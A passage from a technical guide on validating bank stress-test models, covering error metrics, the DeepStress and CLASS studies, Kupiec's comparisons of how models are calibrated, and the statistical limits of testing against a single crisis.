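- Root mean square error is the square root of the average of (*f* − *a*)². Squaring gives large errors much more weight.
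- Misses near the minimum are the cases in which the forecast put a bank on the wrong side of its capital requirement, or close to it.

Mean absolute error and root mean square error can rank models differently. For example, two models might forecast capital ratios for ten banks. Model X misses every bank by 1 point, five too high and five too low. Model Y is 0.5 points too low at nine banks and 5 points too high at the tenth. Both have a bias of about zero. Y has the lower mean absolute error, 0.95 against 1.0, but a much higher root mean square error, 1.65 against 1.0. If only the tenth bank ended below the American minimum of 4.5%, with common equity of 3%, then Y projected 8% for it and X projected 4% at most. A validator who reported only the mean absolute error would have chosen Y, even though only X projected that the bank would fall below the minimum.

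Average errors are a poor guide to forecast accuracy for banks near their minimum capital requirement, because most banks are far above it. The common equity ratio of banks in the EU and its close neighbours reached 16.3% in mid-2025, nearly 5 points above requirements, according to the EBA's *Risk Assessment Report December 2025* (2025). An error of 1 point at a typical bank would not change any supervisor's judgement. Errors are therefore worth reporting separately for banks projected to end within, say, 2 points of their requirement.

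To test forecasts for banks with low capital ratios, the validator should select the banks by their projected ratios, not their actual ones. Many banks that end the year with low ratios had bad luck, so even unbiased forecasts will look too optimistic for that group.

It also helps to separate differences between banks from changes over time. In *Banks’ credit loss forecasts*, Birn, Corrias and colleagues compared banks' expected and actual loss rates, using confidential data that the Basel Committee collected from 2009 to 2022. Banks that expected higher loss rates than others generally had them, but expected rates rarely moved in line with actual rates from year to year. This was partly by design, because regulators want the estimates behind capital requirements to reflect a whole economic cycle. A stress-test model with the same pattern could pass a back-test based only on the ranking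 of banks, but it would be of little use because a stress test has to estimate how far losses rise when the economy worsens.

### A worked case: DeepStress

*A Deep Learning Approach for Dynamic Balance Sheet Stress Testing* (Petropoulos, Siakoulis and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepStress with two conventional methods on American banks. DeepStress forecasts a bank's accounts one year ahead using neural networks, which are models with several layers of simple calculations that a computer adjusts to fit data. The study is old for machine learning research, but it contains enough numbers to check its conclusion against its results.

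Petropoulos and colleagues used more than 175,000 records from banks' quarterly accounts for 2007 to 2015, supplied by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. They trained the models on 80% of the banks for 2008 to 2013 and used the other 20% to choose the design of the networks. They kept the 48,756 records from 2014 and 2015 for out-of-time testing. The models forecast the total capital ratio because the common equity ratio was not available for the whole period.

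They compared five methods:

- The satellite models are nine separate linear equations for items such as loan growth, loan losses and the average risk weight. Each one is a weighted average of many candidate equations.
- The constant balance sheet takes its income and loss rates from the satellite models but assumes no growth and fixed risk-weighted assets.
- The standard network projects nine items together from about 60 inputs.
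- The first Bayesian network treats each of its internal weights as a range of probable values instead of a single number.
- The second Bayesian network also makes small groups of units compete, so that only the strongest in each group passes on a signal.

The results for 2014 and 2015 follow, with average ratios in percent and errors in percentage points. Large banks are those with assets above $200 billion.

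| Method | Average ratio, all banks | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error | Average ratio, large banks | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite models | 20.61 | 11.32 | 2.88 | 15.07 | 3.21 | 2.31 |
| Constant balance sheet | 20.03 | 11.15 | 2.85 | 15.11 | 3.56 | 2.58 |
| Standard network | 18.01 | 11.18 | 2.36 | 12.70 | 2.28 | 1.97 |
| Bayesian network | 18.80 | 15.36 | 2.12 | 13.20 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
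| Bayesian network, competing units | 19.23 | 10.75 | 1.77 | 13.43 | 2.04 | 1.51 |
| Actual | 19.33 | | | 13.75 | | |

The table above corrects what looks like a labelling mistake. The original gives the satellite models an absolute error of 0.15 and a percentage error of 2.88. But 2.88 points is about 15% of the average ratio of 19.33, so Petropoulos and colleagues appear to have swapped the two headings. An earlier version, *Deep-Stress* (Petropoulos, Siakoulis and colleagues, 2019), gives the absolute error as 2.88 and the percentage error as 15.15%, which supports this. The swap was still there in the version presented at a conference, *A Deep Learning Approach for Dynamic Balance Sheet Stress Testing* (Petropoulos, Siakoulis and colleagues, 2022).

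#### Do the results support the conclusion?

Petropoulos and colleagues conclude that all three networks forecast better than both conventional methods, and that the constant balance sheet has the highest error. For large banks, both conclusions are correct on root mean square error and on mean absolute error.

Across all banks, the networks still have the lowest mean absolute errors, but the constant balance sheet has a lower root mean square error than two of the three networks. Its difference from the standard network (11.15 against 11.18) is too small to be meaningful, but the first Bayesian network's error is clearly higher, at 15.36. The constant balance sheet also has slightly lower errors than the satellite models on both measures.

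The root mean square errors are also surprisingly large compared with mean absolute errors of 2 or 3 points. The largest error in any set is at least the square of the root mean square error divided by the mean absolute error. That minimum is about 44 points for the constant balance sheet (11.15² ÷ 2.85) and about 111 points for the first Bayesian network. Errors of that size are possible only at unusual banks, such as small trust companies that make few loans and have capital ratios above 100%. The root mean square errors across all banks therefore depend heavily on a few such banks.

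This calculation assumes that both measures weight every forecast equally, which is uncertain. The 2019 version has the same absolute errors under the heading "Assets Weighted", but its root mean square errors are lower: 7.23 for the standard network, 7.88 for the constant balance sheet and 8.28 for the satellite models. By these figures, the network is clearly more accurate than the constant balance sheet, so the ranking of the two depends on how much weight large banks receive.

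Abildgren (2019), of Denmark's central bank, discussed the work at an EBA workshop and asked how much of the improvement comes from letting the balance sheet change and how much from better estimation. The table offers some evidence on this. The constant balance sheet approach and the satellite models use the same income and loss equations and differ mainly in whether the balance sheet can change. Letting it change reduced the root mean square error for large banks from 3.56 to 3.21, but not for banks as a whole. For large banks, switching from satellite models to networks made a bigger difference. This weakens the recommendation by Petropoulos and colleagues that supervisors rethink tests that use a constant balance sheet.

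#### What the test left out

Petropoulos and colleagues did not include a no-change forecast. A rough substitute, using their figures, is to predict that the average ratio in 2014 and 2015 would equal the average for 2010 to 2013. For all banks, this gives 18.73 against an actual 19.33, an error of 0.60 points. The satellite models were off by 1.28 points, the constant balance sheet by 0.70 and the standard network by 1.32. Only the two Bayesian networks were closer, with errors of 0.53 and 0.10. For large banks, the substitute was off by 0.41 points, and only the network with competing units did better, at 0.32. This compares averages, not individual banks, but it suggests that a proper no-change forecast would have been competitive with the models.

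They also excluded failed banks, reasoning that stress tests apply to healthy ones. But a stress test is meant to find out which of today's healthy banks would fail. More than 300 American banks failed between 2010 and 2013, but only 26 out of roughly 6,000 did in 2014 and 2015, so the exclusion probably changed the errors in the test window very little and did more harm to the training data. Abildgren pointed out that non-linear effects, the main argument for using neural networks, may have been strongest at the banks that failed. Failing banks can also hurt others by defaulting on them or selling assets in a hurry.

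The test has two smaller problems. It covers outcomes from the first quarter of 2014, but the training data run to the end of 2013, so the forecasts for the first three quarters seem to use information from after the forecast date. The formula for projected capital, as printed, also has no term for salaries, tax, dividends or new shares. Omitting salaries and dividends should make projected capital too high, yet all three networks projected too low a ratio on average. If the formula is complete, some other error lowered the projected ratios.

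The most important limitation is the choice of years, because 2014 and 2015 seem to have been easy to forecast. The networks' mean absolute errors were lower in the test window than in the training period, and the same held for all five methods at large banks. The standard network's error at large banks fell from 3.13 to 1.97 points.

The satellite models' bias was also unstable. For large banks, their average projection was 3.1 points too low in the training period and 1.3 points too high in the test window, so a supervisor could not correct it with a fixed margin. The networks did better in this respect because their projections were too low in both periods.

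Petropoulos and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their test cannot fully capture the error in a stress test because it includes no crisis years, and they likened it to a test of a baseline scenario. The 2022 version drops this caveat but uses the same test window. The models were not trained to predict banks' results in 2008 and 2009 either. Each forecast needs three years of earlier figures and the data start in 2007, so the fitted results begin in 2010, and the models used the 2008 and 2009 figures only as inputs to later forecasts. Abildgren suggested fitting the models to pre-crisis data and forecasting capital ratios for 2008 and 2009, using another country's data if the American data did not go back far enough.

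### More recent machine-learning forecasts

More recent studies have applied machine learning to related quantities. Malikkidou and Strohbach come closest to forecasting capital by predicting whether a bank will come close to breaching a requirement. They count a bank as distressed in any quarter in which its common equity ratio is less than 0.5 percentage points above its requirements and supervisory guidance, its ratio of capital to total assets is within 1 point of the minimum, or its liquid assets ratio is within 25 points of the minimum. Few large European banks have failed, so this definition provides more cases to study than failures alone would. It also focuses on the banks for which errors matter most.

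All the inputs are at least a year old, so a supervisor could have made these forecasts at the time, unlike those from DeepStress. But the model cannot project the effect of a scenario for the coming year, because it does not take a scenario as an input.

The published success rates for the later window imply that it contained 430 quarterly bank records, of which only 14 were cases of distress. The counts for the four models follow from the same rates:

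| Model | Distress cases caught, out of 14 | False alarms, out of 416 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 10 | 65 |
| Random forest | 12 | 46 |
| Boosted decision trees | 10 | 46 |
| Neural network | 11 | 88 |

Malikkidou and Strohbach conclude that the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, performed best. It caught the most cases of distress and tied for the fewest false alarms, but it caught only two more records of distress than logistic regression, the traditional method. One bank in trouble for two quarters could account for that difference. About four in five of the random forest's warnings were false, which may be acceptable if a warning only prompts a supervisor to look more closely.

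The window was again calm. Distress affected 14 of its 430 records, or 3%, against 14% of records over the whole period from 2017 to 2023. The published results include the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The random forest scored 0.105, and the decision trees, the best of the four models, scored 0.089. All four did worse than a forecast of zero probability of distress for every bank, which would have scored 14 ÷ 430, or 0.033.

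The random forest still ranks banks well by risk, but its probabilities are much too high to use directly, for instance to estimate how many banks will get into difficulty. This is probably because Malikkidou and Strohbach discarded many healthy records from the training data to make the models more sensitive to distress. Doing so helped the models catch more cases, but it also made distress look far more common than it was.

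Missing data also reduced this study's sample, from 176 banks to 108, but in this case the effect can be checked. Distress made up 13.8% of the records before the reduction and 14.4% after it, so the missing banks were not disproportionately weak.

Other work studies the loan losses that feed into the capital ratio. Wang, Liu and Li (2026), in *Machine Learning for Stress Testing*, examine how to break down the uncertainty in projected credit losses. Scaglioni (2026), in a European Central Bank working paper, uses random forests to estimate the probability that European companies default, and traces the effect on the banks that lend to them. In stress scenarios, the random forest's default probabilities respond more strongly than those from logistic regression.

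A stronger response may be an improvement, but as with the two invented loss equations, data from calm years cannot show which model is right. Random forests predict by averaging past cases that resemble the new one, so once a scenario goes beyond anything in the training data, making it more severe no longer changes the projection. A validator can find that point by running increasingly severe scenarios until the projected default rate levels off.

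## Using the 2007–2009 crisis as the test period

Calm years can't show how a model behaves in a severe recession, so several researchers have tested models on the American banking crisis of 2007–2009. In its pure form, the test is a conditional back-test with the crisis as its out-of-time window. Researchers fit a model to data ending in about mid-2007, give it the actual paths of unemployment, house prices and other variables over the next two or three years, and compare its projections with the banks' accounts.

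### The CLASS model

The CLASS model, built by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is a well-documented example. *Assessing Financial Stability* (Hirtle, Kovner and colleagues, 2014) describes how the model uses public accounts to project the income and capital of the 200 largest American banks. Fifteen of its 22 equations project write-offs on different kinds of loans, and the other seven project items such as interest income, trading income and pay. Each equation starts from the previous quarter's value and usually adjusts it for economic conditions. The model also applies fixed rules, under which assets grow by 5% a year, dividends move slowly towards 45% of profit, and banks issue no shares.

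Hirtle and colleagues started the model from the banks' accounts for mid-2007 and ran it using the actual path of the economy. They compared projected and actual income over nine quarters, but capital over only six, to the end of 2008. In 2009 banks issued shares and cut dividends, in large part because of that year's official stress test, so the capital ratio then reflected those decisions as well as the recession.

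| | Projected | Actual | Differences between banks explained, large banks count more | Differences explained, all banks count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income before loan losses (% of assets, yearly) | 1.54 | 1.47 | 22% | 7% |
| Loans written off (% of loans, yearly) | 1.93 | 1.99 | 67% | 12% |
| Profit after tax (% of assets, yearly) | 0.13 | −0.05 | 9% | 3% |
| Change in common equity ratio (points) | −1.12 | −1.77 | 8% | 9% |

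For the banks as a group, the projected write-offs were almost exactly right, but the projected fall in the capital ratio was more than a third too small. The errors in income and write-offs explain at most about 0.12 points of the 0.18-point error in profit, so other items must account for the rest, perhaps money set aside for losses not yet written off. Hirtle and colleagues also blame the dividend rule, because banks cut their payouts more slowly than it assumed.

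A crisis back-test therefore checks the fixed rules as well as the equations, and the rules can matter more. When Hirtle and colleagues varied asset growth from −1.25% to 2.5% a quarter in projections starting in 2013, the common equity ratio after nine quarters ranged from about 13% down to 9%. That gap of about 4 points is much larger than the total fall of 1.77 points in the crisis.

The last two columns of the table show how well the model predicted differences between banks. It did well on write-offs at large banks, probably because it can distinguish a bank full of construction loans from one full of government bonds. It has no data on individual borrowers, so it can't distinguish good construction loans from bad ones. It explained less than a tenth of the differences in how banks' capital ratios changed. Hirtle and colleagues advise caution in using CLASS for a single bank.

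The comparison also covers only the 164 banks that were still in the data six quarters later. The other 36, or 18% of the original group, had disappeared, presumably through mergers and failures. They probably include some of the banks that fared worst in the crisis.

Hirtle and colleagues also compared CLASS with the Federal Reserve's 2014 stress test of 30 banks. In the same adverse scenario, CLASS projected that the common equity ratio would fall by 1.8 percentage points, while the Federal Reserve projected a fall of 3.6. CLASS was more optimistic than the official models, but the recession in the scenario never happened, so nobody knows which projection would have been closer.

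### Where hindsight gets in

CLASS could not have produced the close match on write-offs in 2007, because Hirtle and colleagues had fitted its equations to data that included the crisis losses it was projecting. They therefore repeated the test with equations fitted only to data up to mid-2007. The share of differences in profit that the model explained fell from 9.4% to 8.2% when large banks counted more, and rose from 2.5% to 7.9% when all banks counted equally.

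This is mildly reassuring about the ranking of banks, but it does not show whether the projected losses were the right size. A model would still explain the same share of the differences if it halved every bank's projected loss rate. A stress test has to get the level of losses right, so a validator should also ask for the average projected and actual figures from the pre-crisis version.

Refitting the equations also does not change which variables they include. Hirtle and colleagues tried at least six versions of each equation on data that ran to early 2012, and chose the variables with the crisis in mind. For example, they describe the trading model as "geared to produce the kind of large trading losses" seen in the crisis, and its equation includes a term that matters only when the interest premium on riskier company bonds rises. An economist in 2007 might not have thought of that term,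 and the data available then might not have supported it.

The choice of scenario can also introduce hindsight. CLASS projections show a growing shortage of capital from 2004, years before market prices showed signs of trouble, and Hirtle and colleagues found the same rise using only the data available at each date. But their stress scenario repeated the 2007–2009 crisis, which a supervisor running the model in 2004 would have had to imagine.

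### Kupiec's comparison

Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, used the crisis to compare ways of building a model. In *On the accuracy of alternative approaches for calibrating bank stress test models* (2018), he tested models that imitate CLASS against models built by selecting variables with statistical rules or by starting from a shorter list of variables.

One of those rules is the Akaike criterion, which scores a regression by

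*n* × ln(*S* ÷ *n*) + 2*k*,

where *n* is the number of observations, *S* the sum of squared errors and *k* the number of coefficients. A lower score is better, so an extra variable has to reduce the first term by more than 2 to earn its place. This is a lenient standard. In a large sample, a variable with no real connection to bank losses passes about 16% of the time. A modeller who considers 20 useless variables one by one will keep about three.

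The Lasso chooses its coefficients *b* to minimise

*S* + λ × (|*b*₁| + |*b*₂| + …),

where the modeller sets the penalty λ, often by testing how well different values predict data left out of the fitting. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero and sets the weak ones to exactly zero. Suppose an ordinary regression on three uncorrelated variables, all measured on the same scale, gives coefficients of 0.50, 0.08 and −0.05. A penalty that takes 0.10 off the size of each would leave 0.40, 0 and 0. The Lasso accepts a slightly worse fit to past data in return for coefficients that owe less to chance.

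With the crisis as the stress scenario, a simple single-equation Lasso model produced the most accurate forecasts "by far". The models differed greatly in accuracy, but nobody could have detected these differences from how well the models fitted the data used to estimate them. Kupiec concludes that stress-test models need new validation methods.

For a validator, the second finding matters more than which model performed best. Model documentation usually contains many statistics on fit, and Kupiec's result implies that a bank could compare two models on all of them and still choose the one that fails in a crisis. The Lasso also has a practical drawback, because a single equation for a bank's overall result doesn't project losses and income separately, so a validator can't check whether errors in the two are cancelling out.

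In a later paper, *Statistical Challenges of Stress Test Financial Stability Assessments* (2020), Kupiec built a separate model for each of the 200 largest American banks as of mid-2008 and forecast their performance over the first three years of the crisis, using actual economic conditions. Simple models again did best, but Kupiec judged that none was accurate "by any absolute standard". The best ones included a new variable that measures how the banking system as a whole is performing. Using the actual path of this variable gives the model part of the outcome it is meant to forecast, and a supervisor using the model would have to specify the variable's path in the scenario.

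The choice of data matters as much as the statistical method. In *Policy uncertainty, financial stability, and stress testing*, Kupiec (2019) applied the same method, similar to CLASS, to each bank's own data and to the data of a single representative bank. The representative-bank forecasts differed dramatically from both the bank-specific forecasts and the actual outcomes.

Such differences could change a supervisor's decisions. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for large American banks, summarises another comparison, in which Kupiec applied six standard models to 14 banks. Depending on the model, between zero and six of the banks were short of capital, and the total shortage ranged from nothing to more than $900 billion. The Forum has an interest in showing that stress tests are unreliable, but it also points out that Kupiec's models use a few broad totals, such as all of a bank's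 construction loans, while the Federal Reserve's use details of individual loans. The official models may or may not be more stable, and the Forum argues that outsiders would need to see more of them to judge.

### Why a good fit in calm years says little

The specification tests behind CLASS help explain how models that fit equally well can forecast so differently. One equation projects the net interest margin, which is interest income minus interest costs, as a percentage of interest-earning assets. A version that used only the previous quarter's margin and a time trend explained 69% of the variation. Adding the mix of each bank's assets raised this to 71%, and adding five economic variables did not change it. For fee income, the figure was 87% with or without the economic variables.

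Most bank ratios change slowly, so last quarter's value is an excellent guide to this quarter's, and there is little left for the economy to explain. A stress test looks nine quarters ahead. After the first quarter, the model has to use its own projection in place of last quarter's actual value, and the economic variables must do more of the work. A high score for fit one quarter ahead is therefore weak evidence about that part of the model. (Trading income is an exception. It jumps around so much that adding economic variables improved the fit from 18% to 48%.)

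Calm data may also contain no information at all on the effect that matters. The CLASS equation for ordinary mortgages is

loss rate = 0.0231 + 0.884 × last quarter's loss rate − 0.00147 × *g* − 0.0192 × *d*,

where *g* is the yearly growth in house prices in percent, and *d* equals *g* when prices are falling and zero when they are rising. The reason for the last term is that a borrower in difficulty can sell the house and repay the loan as long as it is worth more than the debt.

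If prices rise by 5% a year for long enough, the loss rate settles at 0.14%. If yearly price growth then stays at −15% for four quarters, the loss rate climbs to 1.20%. Without the last term, it would reach only 0.23%. But in any sample where prices never fall, *d* is zero in every quarter, so a modeller can't estimate its coefficient, and the equations with and without that term fit equally well.

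A false connection causes the opposite problem. Suppose a modeller has kept a useless variable, the percentage change in share prices, with a coefficient of −0.02. In a quarter when shares move by 5%, the variable shifts the projected loss rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to miss among other errors. In a crisis where shares fall by 30%, it wrongly adds 0.6 points. This may partly explain why the Lasso and other simple models did well in Kupiec's tests, since they have fewer such coefficients.

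The choice of test period can also reverse the conclusion about whether economic variables help forecast bank results. Hirtle and colleagues cite Guerrieri and Welch's finding that these variables only modestly improve forecasts from models like CLASS. The improvement depends on the item being forecast and the years tested. For the 25 largest American banks, with data from 1985 to 2011, an average of simple forecasts based on unemployment, output and house prices beat a no-change forecast of loan write-offs at every horizon. Forecasts based only on financial variables, such as share prices and interest rates, did worse than the no-change forecast. For income before loan losses, even the best combination failed to beat the no-change forecast at every horizon.

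When the test stopped at the end of 2007, the economic variables no longer consistently beat the no-change forecast of write-offs either. A validator in 2007 might reasonably have concluded that house prices added little to a loss model, although they were among its most useful inputs two years later.

### Forecasting bad outcomes directly

A quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile of losses for given economic conditions, such as the loss that banks exceed only one time in ten, whereas an ordinary regression estimates the average. Covas, Rump and Zakrajšek (2013), in *Stress-Testing U.S. Bank Holding Companies*, argue that quantile regression suits stress tests better because loan losses persist longer after a bad surprise than after a good one, so they build up over a run of bad quarters.

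An invented example shows the mechanism. Two models start from a loss rate of 1%, and every quarter brings bad news:

- Linear model: next loss rate = 0.8 × current loss rate + 0.7
- Quantile model: next loss rate = 1.0 × current loss rate + 0.5

Both models project 1.5% for the first quarter. After eight bad quarters, the linear model projects 3.1% and the quantile model 5.0%. A back-test of forecasts one quarter ahead would therefore show little difference between them. Covas and colleagues likewise note that, in their own models, the two methods give clearly different ranges only when forecasting several quarters ahead.

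A quantile model and a linear model each produced a range of possible write-offs for large American banks. The actual losses of 2007–2009 fell within the quantile model's range but were often outside the range from the linear model, which substantially underestimated losses, especially on property loans. This is useful evidence against the linear model but weaker evidence for the quantile model, because a wider range will always contain more outcomes, and a range from zero to 100% would contain them all. A scoring rule that penalises excessive width would make the comparison fairer.

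Covas and colleagues also applied both methods to the Federal Reserve's 2012 stress scenario. The quantile model projected considerably larger capital shortages at almost every bank. Because that scenario did not occur, the larger figures show only that the quantile model is more conservative.

### What one crisis can establish

All of these tests use the same crisis. Data on 164 or 200 banks help to show whether a model can distinguish between banks, but they provide close to one observation of how far losses rise in a severe recession. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no data can yet show how well models fitted to the 2007–2009 crisis will project the next one.

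The evidence is weaker still when researchers try dozens of models on the crisis and publish the best, even if they estimate every coefficient from earlier data. A large winning margin, like the Lasso's in Kupiec's comparison, is less likely to be luck, but it may still reflect something particular to those years.

Government support also changed the outcomes. From October 2008 the US Treasury bought preferred shares in hundreds of banks. Preferred shares count towards total capital but not towards common equity, so a test that uses common equity, as CLASS does, avoids the most direct effect of the support but not the indirect ones. Guarantees and emergency lending probably kept some borrowers and banks from defaulting, so a model that matches the recorded losses predicts losses for a crisis in which the government intervenes.

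The ratio of tier 1 capital, a broader measure that includes common equity and instruments such as preferred shares, rose at the largest American banks in each of the three recessions between 1985 and 2011. Models fitted directly to that history project that a severe recession will raise the ratio. Their forecasts fit the record well, but they would be a poor guide to whether banks could survive without new capital.

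A model that does well on a mortgage crisis may do badly on another kind. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors withdrew their money. CLASS assumes that bonds a bank plans to hold to maturity bring neither gains nor losses, and it does not model deposit runs. Those simplifications had little effect on its accuracy in a test on 2007–2009, when the main losses were on loans.

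There is still a case for using the crisis, because no other recent American test period reaches the conditions that a stress test assumes. In the nine quarters after mid-2007, unemployment rose by about 5 percentage points and house prices fell by roughly 30%, much as in the Federal Reserve's 2026 adverse scenario. Losses from such a crisis would probably be enough to reject one of the two invented loss equations that could not be distinguished using losses from calm years.

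There is good reason to require a test against the 2007–2009 crisis, and especially to take failures seriously. A model that is given the actual economic conditions of those years and projects only mild losses has a fault that calm years would have hidden. Success is harder to interpret because the modeller knew what the model had to explain. Choosing variables by a fixed rule, such as the Lasso, applied only to pre-crisis data reduces this advantage but does not remove it, because someone still has to list the candidate variables, and anyone doing so today knows to include house prices.

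## Estimating uncertainty from very few crises

A crisis back-test on 30 banks produces 30 errors, but they are closely related because all the banks went through the same recession. They therefore provide less information about a model's bias than 30 independent errors would. If a model understates how much unemployment raises defaults, it will be too optimistic about nearly all the banks at once.

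### Thirty banks in one crisis

Let *s* be the standard deviation of a bank's error and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two banks in the same crisis. The variance of the average error across *N* banks is then

*s*² × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *N*.

Suppose the errors in the projected common equity ratio have a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5 between banks. For 30 banks, the variance of the average error is 4 × 15.5 ÷ 30 = 2.07, so its standard error is 1.44 points. The 30 banks therefore provide about as much information on the model's bias as two banks with independent errors, for which the standard error would be 1.41 points. Even 1,000 banks with the same correlation would not provide more information than those two.

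This makes it very hard to detect a bias. For a validator testing at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting a true bias of 1 point, the bias must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard error. With *n* independent crises the standard error falls to 1.44 ÷ √*n*, so *n* must be at least (2.80 × 1.44)² = 16.3, or 17 crises. If a severe banking crisis comes every 25 years, observing 17 would take more than four centuries. With one crisis, the chance of detecting a 1-point bias is about 11%, and a bias would have to be about 4 points to have an 80% chance of detection. For comparison, the whole projected fall in the 2026 American test was 1.6 points.

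The answer depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between banks' errors | Independent banks with the same information | Standard error of the average (points) | Crises needed to detect a 1-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.37 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.44 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.80 | 26 |

A validator can't estimate the correlation from one crisis, because the part of the error that all banks share looks the same as a permanent bias in the model. In the example, the errors within a single crisis would scatter around their average with a standard deviation of only 1.41 points. A validator who treated the banks as independent would divide this by √30 and report a standard error of 0.26 points, when the true figure is more than five times as large.

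The shared error cancels when the validator compares banks with each other. Suppose 15 of the 30 banks specialise in construction loans, and the validator asks whether the model's forecasts are more optimistic for them than for the other 15. The difference between the two average errors has a standard error of 0.52 points, so one crisis gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.4 points. A crisis back-test can therefore help identify which banks a model misjudges, even though it provides little evidence on whether the model's loss forecasts are too low overall.

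More data from the same years does not increase the number of crises. The 48,756 records in DeepStress's test window, for example, cover only eight quarters and no crisis. Market data can add observations, but from the same few crises. Crises in other countries help more, although many happened at the same time in 2008, and differences in lending and accounting make their losses harder to compare.

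### Projecting far outside the data

Even without any correlation between banks, a model fitted to calm years becomes less certain as the scenario moves away from those years. For a straight-line equation with one economic variable, fitted to *n* quarters, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (1 + 1 ÷ *n* + *d*² ÷ (*n* − 1)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the quarterly noise around the line. The distance *d* is how far the scenario lies from the average of the data, measured in standard deviations of the economic variable. The 1 in the brackets represents noise in the quarter being forecast. The other two terms represent parameter uncertainty, which arises because the modeller has only estimated the height and slope of the line.

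If unemployment averaged 4.6% over 80 quarters, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, a scenario with 10% unemployment is six standard deviations above the average. In a linear regression on unemployment with residual standard deviation σ, parameter uncertainty alone gives a standard error of σ√(1/80) = 0.11σ at the average and σ√(1/80 + 36/79) = 0.68σ in the scenario, about six times as large.

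For a single quarter, the total standard error rises only modestly, from 1.01σ to 1.21σ, because most of it comes from noise. But a stress test adds up losses over nine quarters. Independent noise partly averages out, while an error in the slope pushes every quarter's forecast in the same direction. If unemployment stayed at 10% throughout, the standard error of the average quarterly loss rate would be 0.76σ, compared with 0.35σ at the average of the data. A validator who takes the uncertainty from one-quarter forecasts and scales it down for a longer period will miss most of this increase.

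The formula also assumes that the same straight line holds at 10% unemployment. Suppose the modeller has estimated equation A from the earlier example, 1.0 + 0.3 × (*u* − 4), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. At 10% unemployment the equation projects a yearly loss rate of 2.8%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 4.0%. But suppose borrowers run out of savings once unemployment passes 7%, and each further point of unemployment adds 1.0 to the loss rate instead of 0.3. The true loss rate is then 4.9%, well outside the interval.

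If unemployment never exceeded 7% in the data, no statistical test could have revealed the change. More data from calm periods would make the problem slightly worse, because with 800 quarters instead of 80, the interval would narrow to between 1.8% and 3.8% but still be centred on the wrong value.

Adding a crisis to the data lets the modeller see losses at high unemployment. It also makes the formula's interval much narrower, because a few extreme quarters largely determine the slope. Some of that narrowing is unjustified, because the formula treats the errors in those quarters as independent, although a government rescue or an unusual kind of mortgage could have affected all of them.

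### Formal tests of conditional forecasts

Statisticians have developed tests for conditional forecasts, though mainly for economic variables that they can forecast many times. In *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, Clark and McCracken (2015) studied models in which each variable depends on its own recent values and those of the other variables. Central banks use these models to forecast, for example, what inflation will be if interest rates follow a given path.

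The tests give the model the path that did occur, as in a conditional back-test. One checks whether the average error is zero. Another checks whether information available at the forecast date could have predicted the errors, which would mean the model used that information badly. The tests also compare the accuracy of the conditional forecasts with that of ordinary forecasts.

A model can pass on its ordinary forecasts and still give poor conditional ones. In a simplified version of their example, the forecast one period ahead is

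conditional forecast = ordinary forecast + ρ × (assumed interest rate − expected interest rate),

where ρ measures how surprises in inflation move with surprises in the interest rate. The ordinary forecast doesn't use ρ at all.

The same thing can happen with loan losses. Suppose a bank's ordinary forecast is a loss rate of 1.0% and unemployment of 5%. If a scenario puts unemployment at 7%, the conditional forecast of the loss rate is 1.6% when ρ is 0.3 and 2.2% when ρ is 0.6. Two models with these values would have identical records on ordinary forecasts, so a bank that shows its validator only that record has provided no evidence about ρ, on which the stress projection depends.

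Clark and McCracken's tests also account for the coefficients being estimates, which simpler tests of bias ignore. But their theory relies on both the fitting sample and the number of forecasts being large. That is reasonable for decades of quarterly inflation forecasts, but not for bank losses in severe recessions, where there are only one or two observations. A validator can still use the tests on ordinary years, where a failure would be informative.

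### Putting an interval around a stressed ratio

A supervisor who can't measure the error directly can at least estimate how much the projected ratio would change with different data or a different model. Several methods do this, and they cover different sources of uncertainty.

#### The bootstrap

The bootstrap repeats the modelling on artificial samples drawn from the real data:

1. Draw quarters at random from the historical data, allowing repeats, until the sample is as long as the original.
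2. Refit all the satellite models to this sample.
3. Run the stress scenario, adding randomly chosen past errors to represent noise, and record the projected capital ratio.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times. The range from the 50th lowest ratio to the 50th highest is a 90% interval.

This method works for a whole chain of satellite models, for which there is no simple formula. Errors persist from one quarter to the next and affect many banks together, so the validator should draw runs of consecutive quarters and keep all the banks in each quarter. Drawing individual banks from a single crisis would repeat the mistake that gave a standard error of 0.26 points instead of 1.44.

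Even a careful bootstrap gives a poor estimate of uncertainty when the data contain only one crisis. Suppose 20 years of data are divided into ten two-year blocks, and one block contains the crisis. About 35% of the bootstrap samples (0.9¹⁰) will omit the crisis, while others will include it two or three times. The resulting interval mostly measures how much the projection depends on that one block, which is useful, but it doesn't show how the next crisis might differ.

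#### Averaging many equations

A bootstrap of one set of equations does not account for the possibility that the modeller chose the wrong set. Gross and Población studied this problem in *A false sense of security in applying handpicked equations* (2015), using the 2014 European stress test. Documents from that test showed that nearly all banks used a single equation for each item they projected. Many other equations would have passed the same statistical checks, and a bank has an incentive to pick one that projects small losses.

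Gross and Población combined many equations for the default risk of companies in 18 EU countries. They started with 11 economic variables, such as GDP growth, unemployment and interest rates, and considered every combination of up to four, which produced 562 equations for most countries. They gave no weight to equations with implausible signs, such as one in which faster growth raised default risk.

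The remaining equations received weights based on a score like the Akaike criterion, except that each extra coefficient costs the logarithm of the number of observations instead of 2. An equation's weight is proportional to

e^(−score ÷ 2).

An equation whose score is 2 points worse than another's gets 37% of the other's weight. The projection is the weighted average of the equations' projections, and its range includes uncertainty about the choice of equation and the coefficients, as well as the remaining noise. Gross and Población calculated the coefficient and noise parts with a bootstrap.

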